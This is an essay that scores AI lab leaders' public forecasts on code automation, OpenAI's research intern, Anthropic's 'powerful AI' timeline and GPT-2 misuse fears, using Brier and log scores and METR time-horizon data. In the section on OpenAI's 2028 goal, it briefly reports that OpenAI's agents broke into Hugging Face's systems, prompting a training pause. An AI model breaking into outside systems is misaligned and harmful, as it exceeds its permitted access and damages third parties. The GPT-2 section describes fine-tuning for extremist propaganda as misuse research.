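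Anthropic's later figures fit Greenblatt's view better but don't settle the matter. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's developers were producing eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as before they had coding agents, and that the company called this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". In August, with Claude writing most of the merged code, Anthropic still did not believe AI had doubled the speed of its research. Research also depends on ideas and computing power, so engineers could have more than doubled their own speed without research doing the same.

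If output per engineer is eight times the old level, AI's share could pass 85% before people write any less code by hand. If Claude writes 80% of the code, people write the remaining 20%, which is 1.6 times as much as they used to write. If Claude writes 90%, people write 0.8 times as much as before. This assumes that Anthropic counted the same code when it measured output and Claude's share, which may not be right.

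Finally, the percentage of code written by AI depends on what counts as code. Models write huge amounts of it while practising on programming tasks during training, and a lab could reach almost any percentage by including that output. Greenblatt excludes it and counts work that human employees do or might otherwise have done. Amodei's forecast didn't specify what counted, so he and his critics could each choose a definition afterwards.

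### Scoring the 90% forecast

Scoring the forecast requires converting "three to six months" into a probability. Greenblatt assumes that Amodei's median was in the middle of the range, at about four and a half months, which implies a roughly 65% chance of the event happening within six. The table compares this probability and two alternatives with the forecast of a hypothetical outsider who gave the event a 20% chance. It defines the event in terms of merged code at Anthropic, because Amodei came closest on that definition and the evidence for it is reasonably good, though the event still did not happen within six months.

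| Forecaster | Probability by month six | Brier score | Log score (bits) | Bits behind the outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | 20% | 0.04 | −0.32 | 0 |
| Amodei, read as unsure | 50% | 0.25 | −1.00 | 0.7 |
| Amodei, as Greenblatt reads him | 65% | 0.42 | −1.51 | 1.2 |
| Amodei, read as confident | 80% | 0.64 | −2.32 | 2.0 |

On Greenblatt's reading, the outsider gave the actual outcome an 80% probability and Amodei gave it 35%, a ratio of 2.3, or about 1.2 bits. Greenblatt had expected the forecast to fail, and he estimates that a full set of his own probabilities would have beaten Amodei's by a little over one bit.

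If the event had happened, Amodei's 65% forecast would have scored better than a 20% forecast by log₂(0.65/0.20), or 1.7 bits. One miss at 65% therefore doesn't prove bad judgment.

The result still fits poorly with the idea that insiders predict better. If Buck's estimate of a 2.5-month lead is about right, insiders should have a large advantage on a question three to six months away. On the charitable reading, this question was also about Amodei's own company, and he could have asked for the current figure at any time. His remarks that autumn suggest he had only a vague idea of it.

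Greenblatt praises Amodei for making this forecast and worries that criticism like his own will discourage executives from making others. He wants more forecasts that look three to twelve months ahead and address more meaningful questions, such as which engineering tasks AI can do alone. He is more critical of Amodei's failure to admit the miss, and fears the same thing will happen with Anthropic's expectation of "powerful AI" by early 2027.

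### A mid-level engineer in 2025, all of software engineering in 2026

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made a similar forecast without a percentage. On a January earnings call, he said 2025 would be the year when an AI agent for software engineering had "coding and problem-solving abilities of around a good mid-level engineer", according to Fore. He acknowledged that dramatic changes might not come until 2026, and hoped Meta would be the company to bring them about.

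Zuckerberg set no test for this, and the evidence from the end of 2025 is mixed. In October Pachocki said the best models matched the best people at the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. But contest problems come with complete instructions, while a mid-level engineer has to work out what colleagues want and avoid breaking old code.

Cherny reported shipping more than 20 changes a day, all written by Claude, which is closer to real work, though Cherny was supervising. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, was still finding subtle conceptual errors, needlessly complicated code and leftover code that did nothing. The Decoder reports that Anthropic later judged Claude's code from late 2025 to be "somewhat worse than human-written code" at the company. Anthropic can hire very good engineers, so code somewhat worse than theirs could still be as good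 as a mid-level engineer's.

Zuckerberg's forecast probably failed if he meant an agent that could do a mid-level engineer's job. If he meant only writing code to a clear specification, it came true, although the best evidence for that comes from Anthropic's tools, not Meta's.

Nolan paraphrased Amodei as saying at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026 that the industry might be six to twelve months away from AI handling most or all of software engineering from start to finish. This is a much stronger claim than the 90% forecast, because "from start to finish" includes planning, testing and repair, which the share of lines written by AI doesn't measure. The wording is again imprecise, because "most or all" also covers a case where engineers are still employed to supervise the last 10% of the work.

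The early end of that range passed in July 2026, but the late end is January 2027, so the forecast is still open. Anthropic's figure of more than 80% of merged lines in May does not settle it. In January 2026 Cherny added a looser forecast, that most of the industry would see figures similar to Anthropic's "in the coming months", more slowly in some places than in others. Nobody can show that this forecast failed, because it has no deadline and does not define "similar".

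### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI's targets were harder to measure than a share of code. In a livestream on 28 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) said it was planning for an AI research intern by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. Pachocki said that OpenAI might be "quite wrong" about the dates. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the targets plausible but said the company had set goals before and "missed them miserably".

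Altman repeated the warning in a written summary, saying "We may totally fail at this goal" (quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*). But The Information described the announcement as a "very specific prediction".

OpenAI's announced date was mainly a goal, and the forecast attached to it was so cautious that it can hardly affect the company's record. If "plausible" means about 50%, the Brier score is 0.25 whether OpenAI succeeded or failed.

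Whether OpenAI reached the goal depends on what counts as a research intern, which the company had barely defined in October 2025. Pachocki described systems that could "meaningfully accelerate our researchers" by using a large amount of compute. He did not say how long the tasks would be, how much help the system could have, or how OpenAI would measure the acceleration. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports that he set a stricter standard, under which the intern should complete whole packages of work and reliably propose follow-up experiments, but his prepared remarks were not that specific.

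Pachocki gave the length of the tasks later, in March 2026, six months before the deadline. In an interview covered in The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*, he described the intern as a system that could take on tasks "that would take a person a few days". In April, the host of the podcast Unsupervised Learning asked him how OpenAI would know that it had succeeded (*OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, 2026). Pachocki replied that, compared with a full researcher, an intern works "mostly autonomously" for a shorter time or needs a more specific task, but he gave no threshold for either.

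On 6 September 2026 OpenAI declared the goal met. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines an intern as a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The few days match what Pachocki said in March, and "well-defined" is close to his answer in April. "Under human direction" is new, and allows the system to need more help. None of this is unreasonable, since human interns also get well-defined tasks and a supervisor, but OpenAI published the complete definition only on the day it announced the result.

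### The evidence for the intern

The most quoted figure from the September report is 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in OpenAI's research organisation. In *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, Kahn (2026) took this to mean that agents produce more than three days of research output for each day that people work.

OpenAI's count of agent-workdays measures running time, as Jungco (2026) explains in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*. OpenAI adds up the hours that all its agents run, including agents that other agents start, and divides by eight. The total is 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human day, or 3.1 agent-workdays. Four agents that run for six hours each would add three agent-workdays even if all four failed.

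Other figures in the report show how much researchers use agents. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of computing a day at OpenAI's public prices, and the heaviest tenth were using more than $7,000. The number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since OpenAI started counting in January 2025, although the company's compute had also grown a lot. Researchers were asking for less technical help in one of the main internal channels, and one team had stopped holding sessions to help colleagues with their experiments. High-level planning was still a very small part of what the agents did.

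OpenAI's best evidence of its agents' ability is how often they succeed at the tasks researchers give them. An AI classifier estimated how long each task would have taken a person and judged whether the agent had succeeded. Success rates generally rose from January to July 2026 across several levels of difficulty. But over the last six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which may have inflated the success rate if those tasks failed more often than the others.

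Tasks of four to eight hours take at most one working day, while OpenAI's definition includes tasks of a few days. Agents probably need more help with the longer tasks, since the report says the need for human steering grows with complexity. The definition allows for this help because it only requires agents to work under human direction.

OpenAI's evidence is weakest on the one thing it named at the start, that interns would meaningfully speed up its researchers. The company reports more code, more experiments and more use of agents, and says these findings fit with a broad internal impression that the tools are speeding up research. That impression is some evidence, but OpenAI gives no measured speed-up and warns that overall progress probably won't increase as fast as the figures it reports.

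Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, defined it, measured the results and judged whether they met it, and that outsiders cannot check the work. It accepts that the figures are probably accurate, but a company that can choose its definition after seeing the results can nearly always find one that it meets.

A little evidence predates the declaration. In July 2026 Noam Brown, a senior OpenAI researcher, told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks. That is close to what an ordinary listener would have understood by an intern-level assistant, and Brown said it two months before OpenAI published its definition. But he works for OpenAI, and "most tasks" could mean mostly short ones. A better test would have given agents and human interns the same projects, each lasting a few days,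 and had reviewers from outside the company grade the results without knowing who had done them.

OpenAI probably met the goal as an ordinary listener would have understood it in October 2025. Its researchers were using agents all day, at considerable expense, for work that interns and junior engineers might once have done. The agents' need for some guidance does not disqualify them, since interns need it too. The case would be much weaker if MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East was right about the tougher standard, because the report does not show that agents can reliably propose the next experiment.

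This looks like a better result for insiders than the 90% forecast, and inside knowledge may have helped. Altman said in the livestream that OpenAI develops many separate improvements and can predict "fairly well" what they will achieve together. In April Pachocki thought the company already had most of the pieces it needed for the intern, which outsiders could not have known. But OpenAI could direct its staff and computing power towards the target and decide what would count as reaching it, so its success is only partly evidence of foresight.

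### The automated researcher of March 2028

The second half of OpenAI's plan is still open, and the company has already changed how it describes the goal. In October 2025 Pachocki spoke of a "fully automated AI researcher" that could deliver larger research projects autonomously. By March 2026 he described a group of agents that could tackle complex problems in mathematics, physics, biology, chemistry, economics and politics, with people setting the goals. In September OpenAI wrote of a researcher "that can work under human supervision" to advance deep learning and alignment. A system could meet the September description and still fall well short of the other two.

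Altman seems to have expected some of this. He said in the livestream that the goal was to have a true automated researcher by March 2028 and to "define what that means", which he thought more useful than arguing over the meaning of artificial general intelligence. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* also reports these remarks. OpenAI still has time to define the goal properly, and could publish the length of the projects, the amount of human help allowed and the name of an outside judge well before anyone knows the result.

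OpenAI could also miss its 2028 date because it slowed or stopped development for safety reasons, even if it was right about what the technology could do. In summer 2026 it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI has said that it will slow or stop development again if it cannot make its systems safe enough.

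### Verdicts as of 5 December 2026

| Statement | Made | Deadline | Plain verdict | Charitable verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zuckerberg: an AI agent will have the abilities of a good mid-level engineer | January 2025 | December 2025 | Probably missed | Met, for coding to a clear specification |
| Amodei: AI will write 90% of the code | March 2025 | September 2025 | Missed by a wide margin | Missed; about half of merged code at Anthropic |
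| Amodei: AI "may" write essentially all of the code | March 2025 | March 2026 | Did not happen, but he asserted only a possibility | True of some engineers |
| OpenAI: an automated AI research intern (goal) | October 2025 | September 2026 | Probably met | Met, by OpenAI's own definition |
| Amodei: AI may handle most or all of software engineering | January 2026 | January 2027 | Open | Open |
| OpenAI: a fully automated AI researcher (goal) | October 2025 | March 2028 | Open | Open |

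## Public forecasts of general capability, from GPT-5 to "powerful AI"

Lab leaders have also predicted how capable AI would become in general, often in terms like "smarter than any human" that are harder to check than the share of code AI writes. The most ambitious forecast with a date came from Anthropic, which told the White House science office in March 2025 that it expected AI at the level of Nobel Prize winners, across most disciplines, by late 2026 or early 2027. That deadline hasn't passed, but the deadlines for several vaguer forecasts have.

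### Forecasts that have come due

In August 2023 Amodei thought that within two or three years a model might seem like a generally well-educated person to someone who talked to it for an hour. This came true on a plain reading, since by August 2026 the leading models could hold an informed conversation on almost any subject.

Amodei's forecast would have failed if he had predicted that models could do a well-educated person's job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. None of the models met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

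Altman wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents may join the workforce that year and materially change what companies produce. This came true at some software companies, and at Anthropic in particular, where Claude was writing about half of the merged code by October and staff said it sped them up by 20% to 40%. There is much less evidence of it elsewhere. Altman also gets less credit because he only said "may". If that means a 40% chance, the forecast gets a Brier score of 0.36 even if it comes true, and always saying 50% would get 0.25 (lower is better).

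Elon Musk, who founded xAI, has given several dates for AI smarter than any human. In 2024 he expected it by about the end of 2025, and in January 2026 he suggested the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest. The first forecast was wrong, since the best model METR had measured by the end of 2025 still failed about half of the software tasks that take a professional five hours. The later dates have not yet passed, but a forecast that moves back a year each time it comes due is of very little use to planners.

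Insiders have sometimes expected too little. ChatGPT's reception surprised the people who had worked on it, though they misjudged demand more than ability. In late 2025, Altman said he expected AI to move from tasks of several hours to tasks of several days during 2026. He was about right, while many people were too cautious. AI made that move on METR's tests, though OpenAI's own agents were much less reliable on the work its researchers gave them.

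### GPT-5

In February 2025, Altman told an audience in Berlin that he didn't expect to be smarter than GPT-5. At its launch that August, he compared using it to talking to an expert with a doctorate in any subject. Many users were disappointed, and after complaints about the removal of the older GPT-4o, OpenAI brought it back within days.

GPT-5's measured gains were respectable but not dramatic. METR usually measures a model by its time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time. As METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it pays skilled professionals to do software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve that gives the model's chance of success at each length. Because task length is the time people take, it reflects how hard the task is for them,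 and a model may finish much faster.

GPT-5's time horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. A forum post in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) compares this with 1 hour 50 minutes for xAI's Grok 4 and 1 hour 32 minutes for OpenAI's o3. METR had added o3 to its chart less than four months before GPT-5. At the rate of increase from o3 to GPT-5, the time horizon would double about every 195 days.

Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated a time-horizon doubling time of 135 days for 2025 as a whole, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days over the longer record. GPT-5's gain over o3 was therefore close to the 2024 pace. Greenblatt, an outsider, had seen reasonably good arguments for a much larger jump, to about eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5's time horizon was less than a third of that.

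Altman's February forecast can't be scored because "smarter than me" has no threshold. When he compared GPT-5 with an expert, he was estimating its ability at the time, and METR's results count against that estimate. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. An expert with a doctorate would be unlikely to fail a third of such tasks every time. The comparison is easier to defend if Altman meant only answering questions.

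### What Anthropic predicted

Anthropic has stated its forecast in several ways, which Greenblatt compares in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* (Redwood Research, November 2025). In a blog post about its recommendations to the White House, Anthropic wrote that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". In the submission itself, it made the weaker claim that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". It also stated there, without qualification, that powerful AI would be built during the current administration, which ends in January 2029.

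The blog post attributed the expectation to Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, but Amodei wrote there only that powerful AI could come as early as 2026, and that it could also take much longer.

Wark's analysts most often read "we expect" as 80%, which would make Anthropic's forecast a confident one, but if the company meant only "could", it hardly made a forecast. Greenblatt interprets the statement as about a 50% chance of powerful AI by early 2027. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, confirmed in September 2025 that something like this was still the company's view. But it was a forecast by the company's leaders more than by its staff, since Greenblatt knew of nobody at Anthropic apart from Clark and Amodei who expected powerful AI so soon.

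Anthropic's financial plans also raise doubts about how firmly it held the view. The Information reported in 2025 that the company projected $70 billion of revenue for 2028, which some readers thought far too low for a firm that expected to have a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" by then. This is weak evidence, because companies like to set targets they can beat, and the effect of such a system on revenue is hard to forecast.

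### The definition, part by part

Anthropic's definition of powerful AI first requires the system to be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. Amodei's examples are proving unsolved theorems, writing extremely good novels and writing difficult codebases from scratch.

AI systems had proved famous open theorems by December 2026, which meets the first example. They have partly met the example about codebases. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes how, by March 2026, agents had written a web browser and a C compiler and ported a very large game, projects that would take people weeks or months. The results were imperfect, and the tasks came with unusually precise specifications. Nobody has set a test for whether a novel is extremely good.

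"Most relevant fields" is the harder condition. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning is easier because a computer can check the answer. It warned that progress in other fields may not have accelerated as much.

METR has tested models on work that needs more judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and that METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A system can prove a great theorem and still be poor at deciding which experiment is worth running, but Anthropic's definition requires both abilities.

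The second part of the definition requires powerful AI to have access to everything a person uses when working remotely, including video, a mouse and keyboard, and the internet, and to use it better than the most capable humans. Models already have most of this access and are quickly getting better at using it, but they don't yet have the required skill. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra completed 72.6% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, taking about 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor completed 65.7%, taking about 75 minutes per task.

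Powerful AI should also work alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks, asking for clarification when a good employee would. The evidence on this conflicts. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that METR estimated in its November update that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. But when OpenAI's staff delegated research tasks that take a person two to four hours, agents finished only 46% of them, according to OpenAI's own figure in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

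Finally, the lab should be able to run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so their speed is probably below this range on long tasks. The number of copies depends mostly on how much hardware the lab owns.

No known system had met the whole definition by 5 December 2026. Systems fell short most clearly in work that requires judgment, while mathematics was their clearest success. An unreleased model could be further along. In September, however, METR (2026) tested a then-unreleased version of Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's strongest models, and thought it unlikely, though METR was uncertain, that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

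### Greenblatt's test and his 6%

"Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner" would leave a lot of room for argument in 2027, so Greenblatt turned the definition into three things that powerful AI should be able to do:

- advance AI research without human help, at least as fast as people would have advanced it
- do virtually all the remote research work of any one company, in most scientific fields
- do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely

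The second and third don't require AI to take over every company or job at once, since there might not be enough computing power for that. But Greenblatt thought Amodei's description implied enough copies of the AI to do perhaps a quarter or more of America's remote white-collar work.

Greenblatt would count the forecast as clearly false if AI obviously couldn't do any of the three by the start of July 2027. This deadline is generous, since he takes "early 2027" to mean the first four months of the year and allows another two. He also doesn't require a public release, because Anthropic predicted only that someone would build such a system.

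Greenblatt gave this a 6% chance. His main reason was METR's trend, which pointed to a time horizon of 16 hours at the end of 2026, or three hours at 80% reliability. Fully automating even the engineering part of AI research would require reliable work on projects that take months. He also thought METR's tidy tasks were easier than a typical task inside a lab.

Greenblatt also expected delays after that point. Beating a decent professional is easier than beating the best engineers at their hardest tasks, and AI has often taken more than a year to get from one to the other. He estimated that making engineers effectively ten times faster might speed up AI progress by only about 70%. He thought powerful AI could arrive one to four years after engineering was automated.

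A sudden breakthrough could have overridden all of this, but Greenblatt thought breakthroughs large enough to break the trend happened roughly once a decade in software engineering.

The counterargument Greenblatt took most seriously was that the trend was too new to extrapolate with confidence. In the 18 months to late 2025, AI agents had gone from barely being able to do software engineering to being decent at many kinds of it, and another 18 months like that might be enough to automate the job. This persuaded him to give a 15% chance that AI would be making engineers at AI companies more than ten times faster by the end of 2026. He still thought powerful AI by early 2027 was less likely than not, even if labs had fully automated engineering by then.

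### The milestones on the way

Anthropic did not publish what it expected to happen before powerful AI arrived, apart from Amodei's forecasts about code. Greenblatt therefore inferred the intermediate steps by working backwards from Anthropic's date of March 2027. He started with *AI 2027*, a scenario by outside forecasters in which AI takes over AI research, and judged that something like powerful AI appears in it in September 2027. He thought October 2025 in the real world resembled June 2025 in the scenario, 27 months before that point. Anthropic's date was only 17 months after October 2025, so he compressed the scenario to about 60% of its length.

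The speed-ups in the table are for research engineering as a whole, including design and meetings. A threefold speed-up is worth as much to a company as having all its engineers work three times as fast. The task lengths are for ordinary internal engineering tasks that AI completes more than half the time.

| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | Length of task | What is known |
|---|---|---|---|
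| March 2026 | 1.8 times | A day | Task length close; no good measure of the speed-up |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Two weeks | Task length well behind; speed-up unclear |
| September 2026 | 5 times | Many months | Task length far behind; speed-up perhaps exceeded at Anthropic |
| December 2026 | Research engineering fully automated | | No public sign of it by 5 December |

Greenblatt assumed that the time horizon for real tasks inside a lab is about half of METR's figure. In February 2026 METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which gives about six hours of internal work, not far from the March milestone of one day. The gap was much wider in June, when the milestone was two weeks. Working back from METR's November result at the doubling rate Faisal reports gives a METR time horizon of about 15 hours in June, or less than one working day of internal tasks.

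Speed-ups are harder to compare because few people have measured them well. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small pilot that randomly assigned participants either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

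This compares two models and doesn't measure how much either helps compared with working without AI. But Greenblatt's schedule required a gain of about 1.6 or 1.7 times between March and June, and a single change of model produced roughly that improvement. The pilot used one task with an easily measured result, which is the kind of work where AI helps most.

Cotra (2026) gives a much larger estimate for September in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Working backwards from METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, Cotra concluded that AI might be making the company's researchers ten times as fast, but calls this very uncertain. Anthropic staff informally reported a speedup of about 12 times. If either estimate is even roughly right, Anthropic passed the fivefold milestone in September or soon after, and the event to which Greenblatt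 gave a 15% chance has probably happened.

AI could make researchers ten times as fast even while failing at half of the tasks that take a person a morning. Suppose a task takes an engineer three hours by hand, and an agent succeeds at it 46% of the time. Writing the instructions and checking the result takes the engineer ten minutes per attempt. If failed attempts take up no other time and each new attempt has the same chance of success, the engineer spends an average of 22 minutes per success, about an eighth of the time the task takes by hand. This estimate is optimistic, because real failures often recur or go unnoticed. Still, the example shows why a large speed-up is weak evidence of automation, since these agents are useful only when someone checks their work.

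Differences between the companies might also explain some of the conflict. The 46% figure comes from OpenAI, while the tenfold estimate concerns Anthropic, whose internal models may be better.

### The trend that was too slow

Greenblatt's main argument against Anthropic relied on a trend that turned out to underestimate progress. Cotra, a forecaster now at METR, made the same kind of mistake and documented it.

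In January 2026 the best measured time horizon was about five hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra allowed for some acceleration and gave a median of 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than about 40. The next month, METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Opus 4.6. By March Cotra thought the January forecast was much too conservative and guessed that the end-of-year figure would be over 100 hours.

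On 8 May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that METR could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. This suggests that the model had reached roughly the level Greenblatt's trend gave for the end of December, more than seven months early. The estimate for Opus 4.6 already had a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few long tasks left that models couldn't do.

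METR then added much longer tasks. Faisal reports a working week for November, or about 40 hours, which is 2.5 times the level Greenblatt's trend implied for the end of the year. At the old rate of doubling, models would have needed another eight or nine months to reach that level. In January, Cotra gave a result that high a one-in-five chance. The March guess now looks too high, unless the new tasks are harder than the old ones.

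The exact figures are somewhat uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the time horizons by a factor of 2.3. An error that affected all the models equally would shift the old forecast and the new result together, so it wouldn't explain why the trend was too slow.

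The difficulty of doubling a time horizon can also depend on the length of the tasks. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, while longer tasks become steadily harder. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Unlike the recent progress on METR's chart, some of the early progress was easier than it looked.

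*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a broader objection, comparing estimates based on METR's chart with what OpenAI and Google have published about how their staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, Naam's figures imply a time horizon of about 12 minutes for real work at OpenAI and nine at Google, while the chart implied nearly 27 hours for the best models in September. Naam also found that OpenAI's figure had grown much more slowly since June than the chart would predict.

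Part of this gap may arise because some of the tasks researchers set are impossible, or so badly explained that a person would fail too. OpenAI's figures give some support for this. On METR's tasks, GPT-5's time horizon at 50% success was five or six times its time horizon at 80%. At OpenAI the same ratio seems to be above ten, so success falls unusually slowly as tasks get longer, and many short tasks must fail for reasons other than their length.

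Still, the gap is far larger than Greenblatt allowed for. Halving METR's 40 hours gives 20 hours for real work, but OpenAI's agents were finishing a little under half of tasks that take two to four hours. Greenblatt underestimated how fast models would improve on METR's tests and overestimated how much of that ability would carry over to ordinary work in a lab. He predicted that AI would typically manage almost a day's work by the end of 2026. On the length of real tasks, that prediction was more accurate than the schedule he built for Anthropic, though it may still have been too high. The schedule was probably more accurate on speed-ups, at least at Anthropic, since his own prediction was about 1.75 times.

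### An open verdict

Anthropic's forecast is open, and the evidence from 2026 makes it more plausible than it looked in November 2025, though still unlikely. Greenblatt had said he would raise his probability from 6% to about 15% if, by June, engineers were three times as fast and AI was usually completing tasks of several weeks. At most the speed-up has happened, so by his reasoning the chance should be below 15%.

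Others see more reason to expect it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR's findings as showing Anthropic several months ahead of *AI 2027*. Greenblatt places powerful AI in September 2027 in that scenario, so a lead of several months would put it in spring or early summer, close to Anthropic's date. But this lead is in the pace of research, while the length of tasks that AI completes alone is behind the scenario.

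Cotra suggests one way the remaining gap could close quickly. A project that takes a team a year is mostly a collection of tasks that each take a few weeks. Once agents can reliably do 80-hour tasks, some could manage projects by dividing the work among other agents, and the length of the whole project might stop mattering. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because people on a long project rely on an understanding of the whole that they never write down. METR's finding that models design poor tests is another reason for doubt, since managers have to decide what to work on.

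If no system passes Greenblatt's test by July 2027, his 6% forecast will get a Brier score of 0.004. Anthropic's forecast will get 0.25 if it meant 50%, and 0.64 if it meant 80%. On the log score, Greenblatt would beat a 50% forecast by only 0.9 bits, but he would lose to it by 3.1 bits if powerful AI did arrive by then.

The first of Greenblatt's three conditions should be the easiest to judge. A lab could give a system a research budget and let it choose and run its own experiments for a few months, with people answering only occasional questions about priorities. The lab could then compare the system's progress with what its researchers used to achieve. On a strict reading, Anthropic's forecast would be true only if the system also met the other two conditions, but meeting the first would make it hard to call the forecast clearly false.

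Outsiders would need to see the results to check the forecast. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. If it does the same in 2027, its staff may know whether the forecast came true well before anyone else can.

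## Feared misuse and actual use of released models, from GPT-2 to ChatGPT

Before releasing a model, a lab can test what it can do but has to guess how people will use it. OpenAI has published several such guesses since 2019, along with at least some evidence of how people then used the models. The best-documented case is GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019 and released in full that November.

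### What OpenAI wrote about GPT-2

In its GPT-2 announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI wrote that "we are not releasing the trained model" because of concerns about malicious applications, and it published a much smaller version instead. The announcement didn't include the phrase "too dangerous to release", which many people remember as OpenAI's. The Gradient's *OpenAI*, an open letter asking for the full model, traced the phrase to media coverage. Years later, The Decoder attributed almost the same words to OpenAI.

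OpenAI wrote that it could "imagine" people using such models to generate misleading news articles, impersonate others online, produce abusive or faked posts for social media, and automate spam and phishing. The announcement was worded as a warning rather than a forecast, and gave no dates or probabilities. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today".

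Jack Clark, who helped write the GPT-2 announcement while at OpenAI, recalled in *Import AI 375* (2024) that the team had seen these harms as imminent and significant. That expectation was more definite than the announcement because it included a claim about timing, which could turn out to be wrong.

Critics attacked the announcement at once. Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* that many academic researchers thought the claims were overblown and some suspected a publicity stunt. The digital rights group EFF objected that OpenAI was hinting at dangers without backing them up. Clark later conceded that this was partly true, since OpenAI had done no experiment on impersonation, though it had supported its fear about fake news with a study comparing synthetic and real articles.

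OpenAI reported that GPT-2 usually took a few tries to produce a good sample and sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. Anyone who wanted convincing propaganda would have had to read the output and throw much of it away.

### Nine months of staged release

OpenAI released four versions of GPT-2, from smallest to largest, and used the time between releases to study the risks. The sizes in the table come from OpenAI's final account. Its first posts gave slightly lower parameter counts for the three smaller versions. The last column shows how credible readers found the news articles each version generated, on a scale up to 10.

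| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility score |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Not reported |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The scores come from Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University, who had early access to the larger versions of GPT-2. In their first experiment, they gave the model the opening of a real *New York Times* story, had it write the rest, and picked the most readable results, as a human propagandist might. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group of readers found these articles credible, compared with 83% for real *Times* articles.

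Kreps and McCain then replaced the human selection with a script that removed obvious faults, which is closer to how an automated spam operation would work. This second experiment produced the scores in the table. Going from 355 million to 774 million parameters added 0.65 points, but doubling the size again added only 0.19. OpenAI cited that small gain as a reason for releasing the full model. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that readers often noticed mistakes in the articles but explained them away because the story seemed plausible.

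Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained GPT-2 further on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist texts, and got models that could write propaganda for each ideology. The experiment showed that extremists with the skill and motivation could adapt GPT-2, but it couldn't show how many did so.

OpenAI also built a detector, which recognised text from the full model about 95% of the time. In August the company had estimated that a detector in real use would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. A less accurate detector can wrongly flag many human posts. Suppose 100 of a website's 10,000 posts are machine-written, and a detector classifies 95% of each kind correctly. It catches 95 machine-written posts but also flags 495 human ones, so about five out of six flagged posts are human. At 99.9% accuracy, it wrongly flags about ten. OpenAI's detector was less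 accurate on short texts, and passed 90% only at about 70 words, which is longer than many social media posts.

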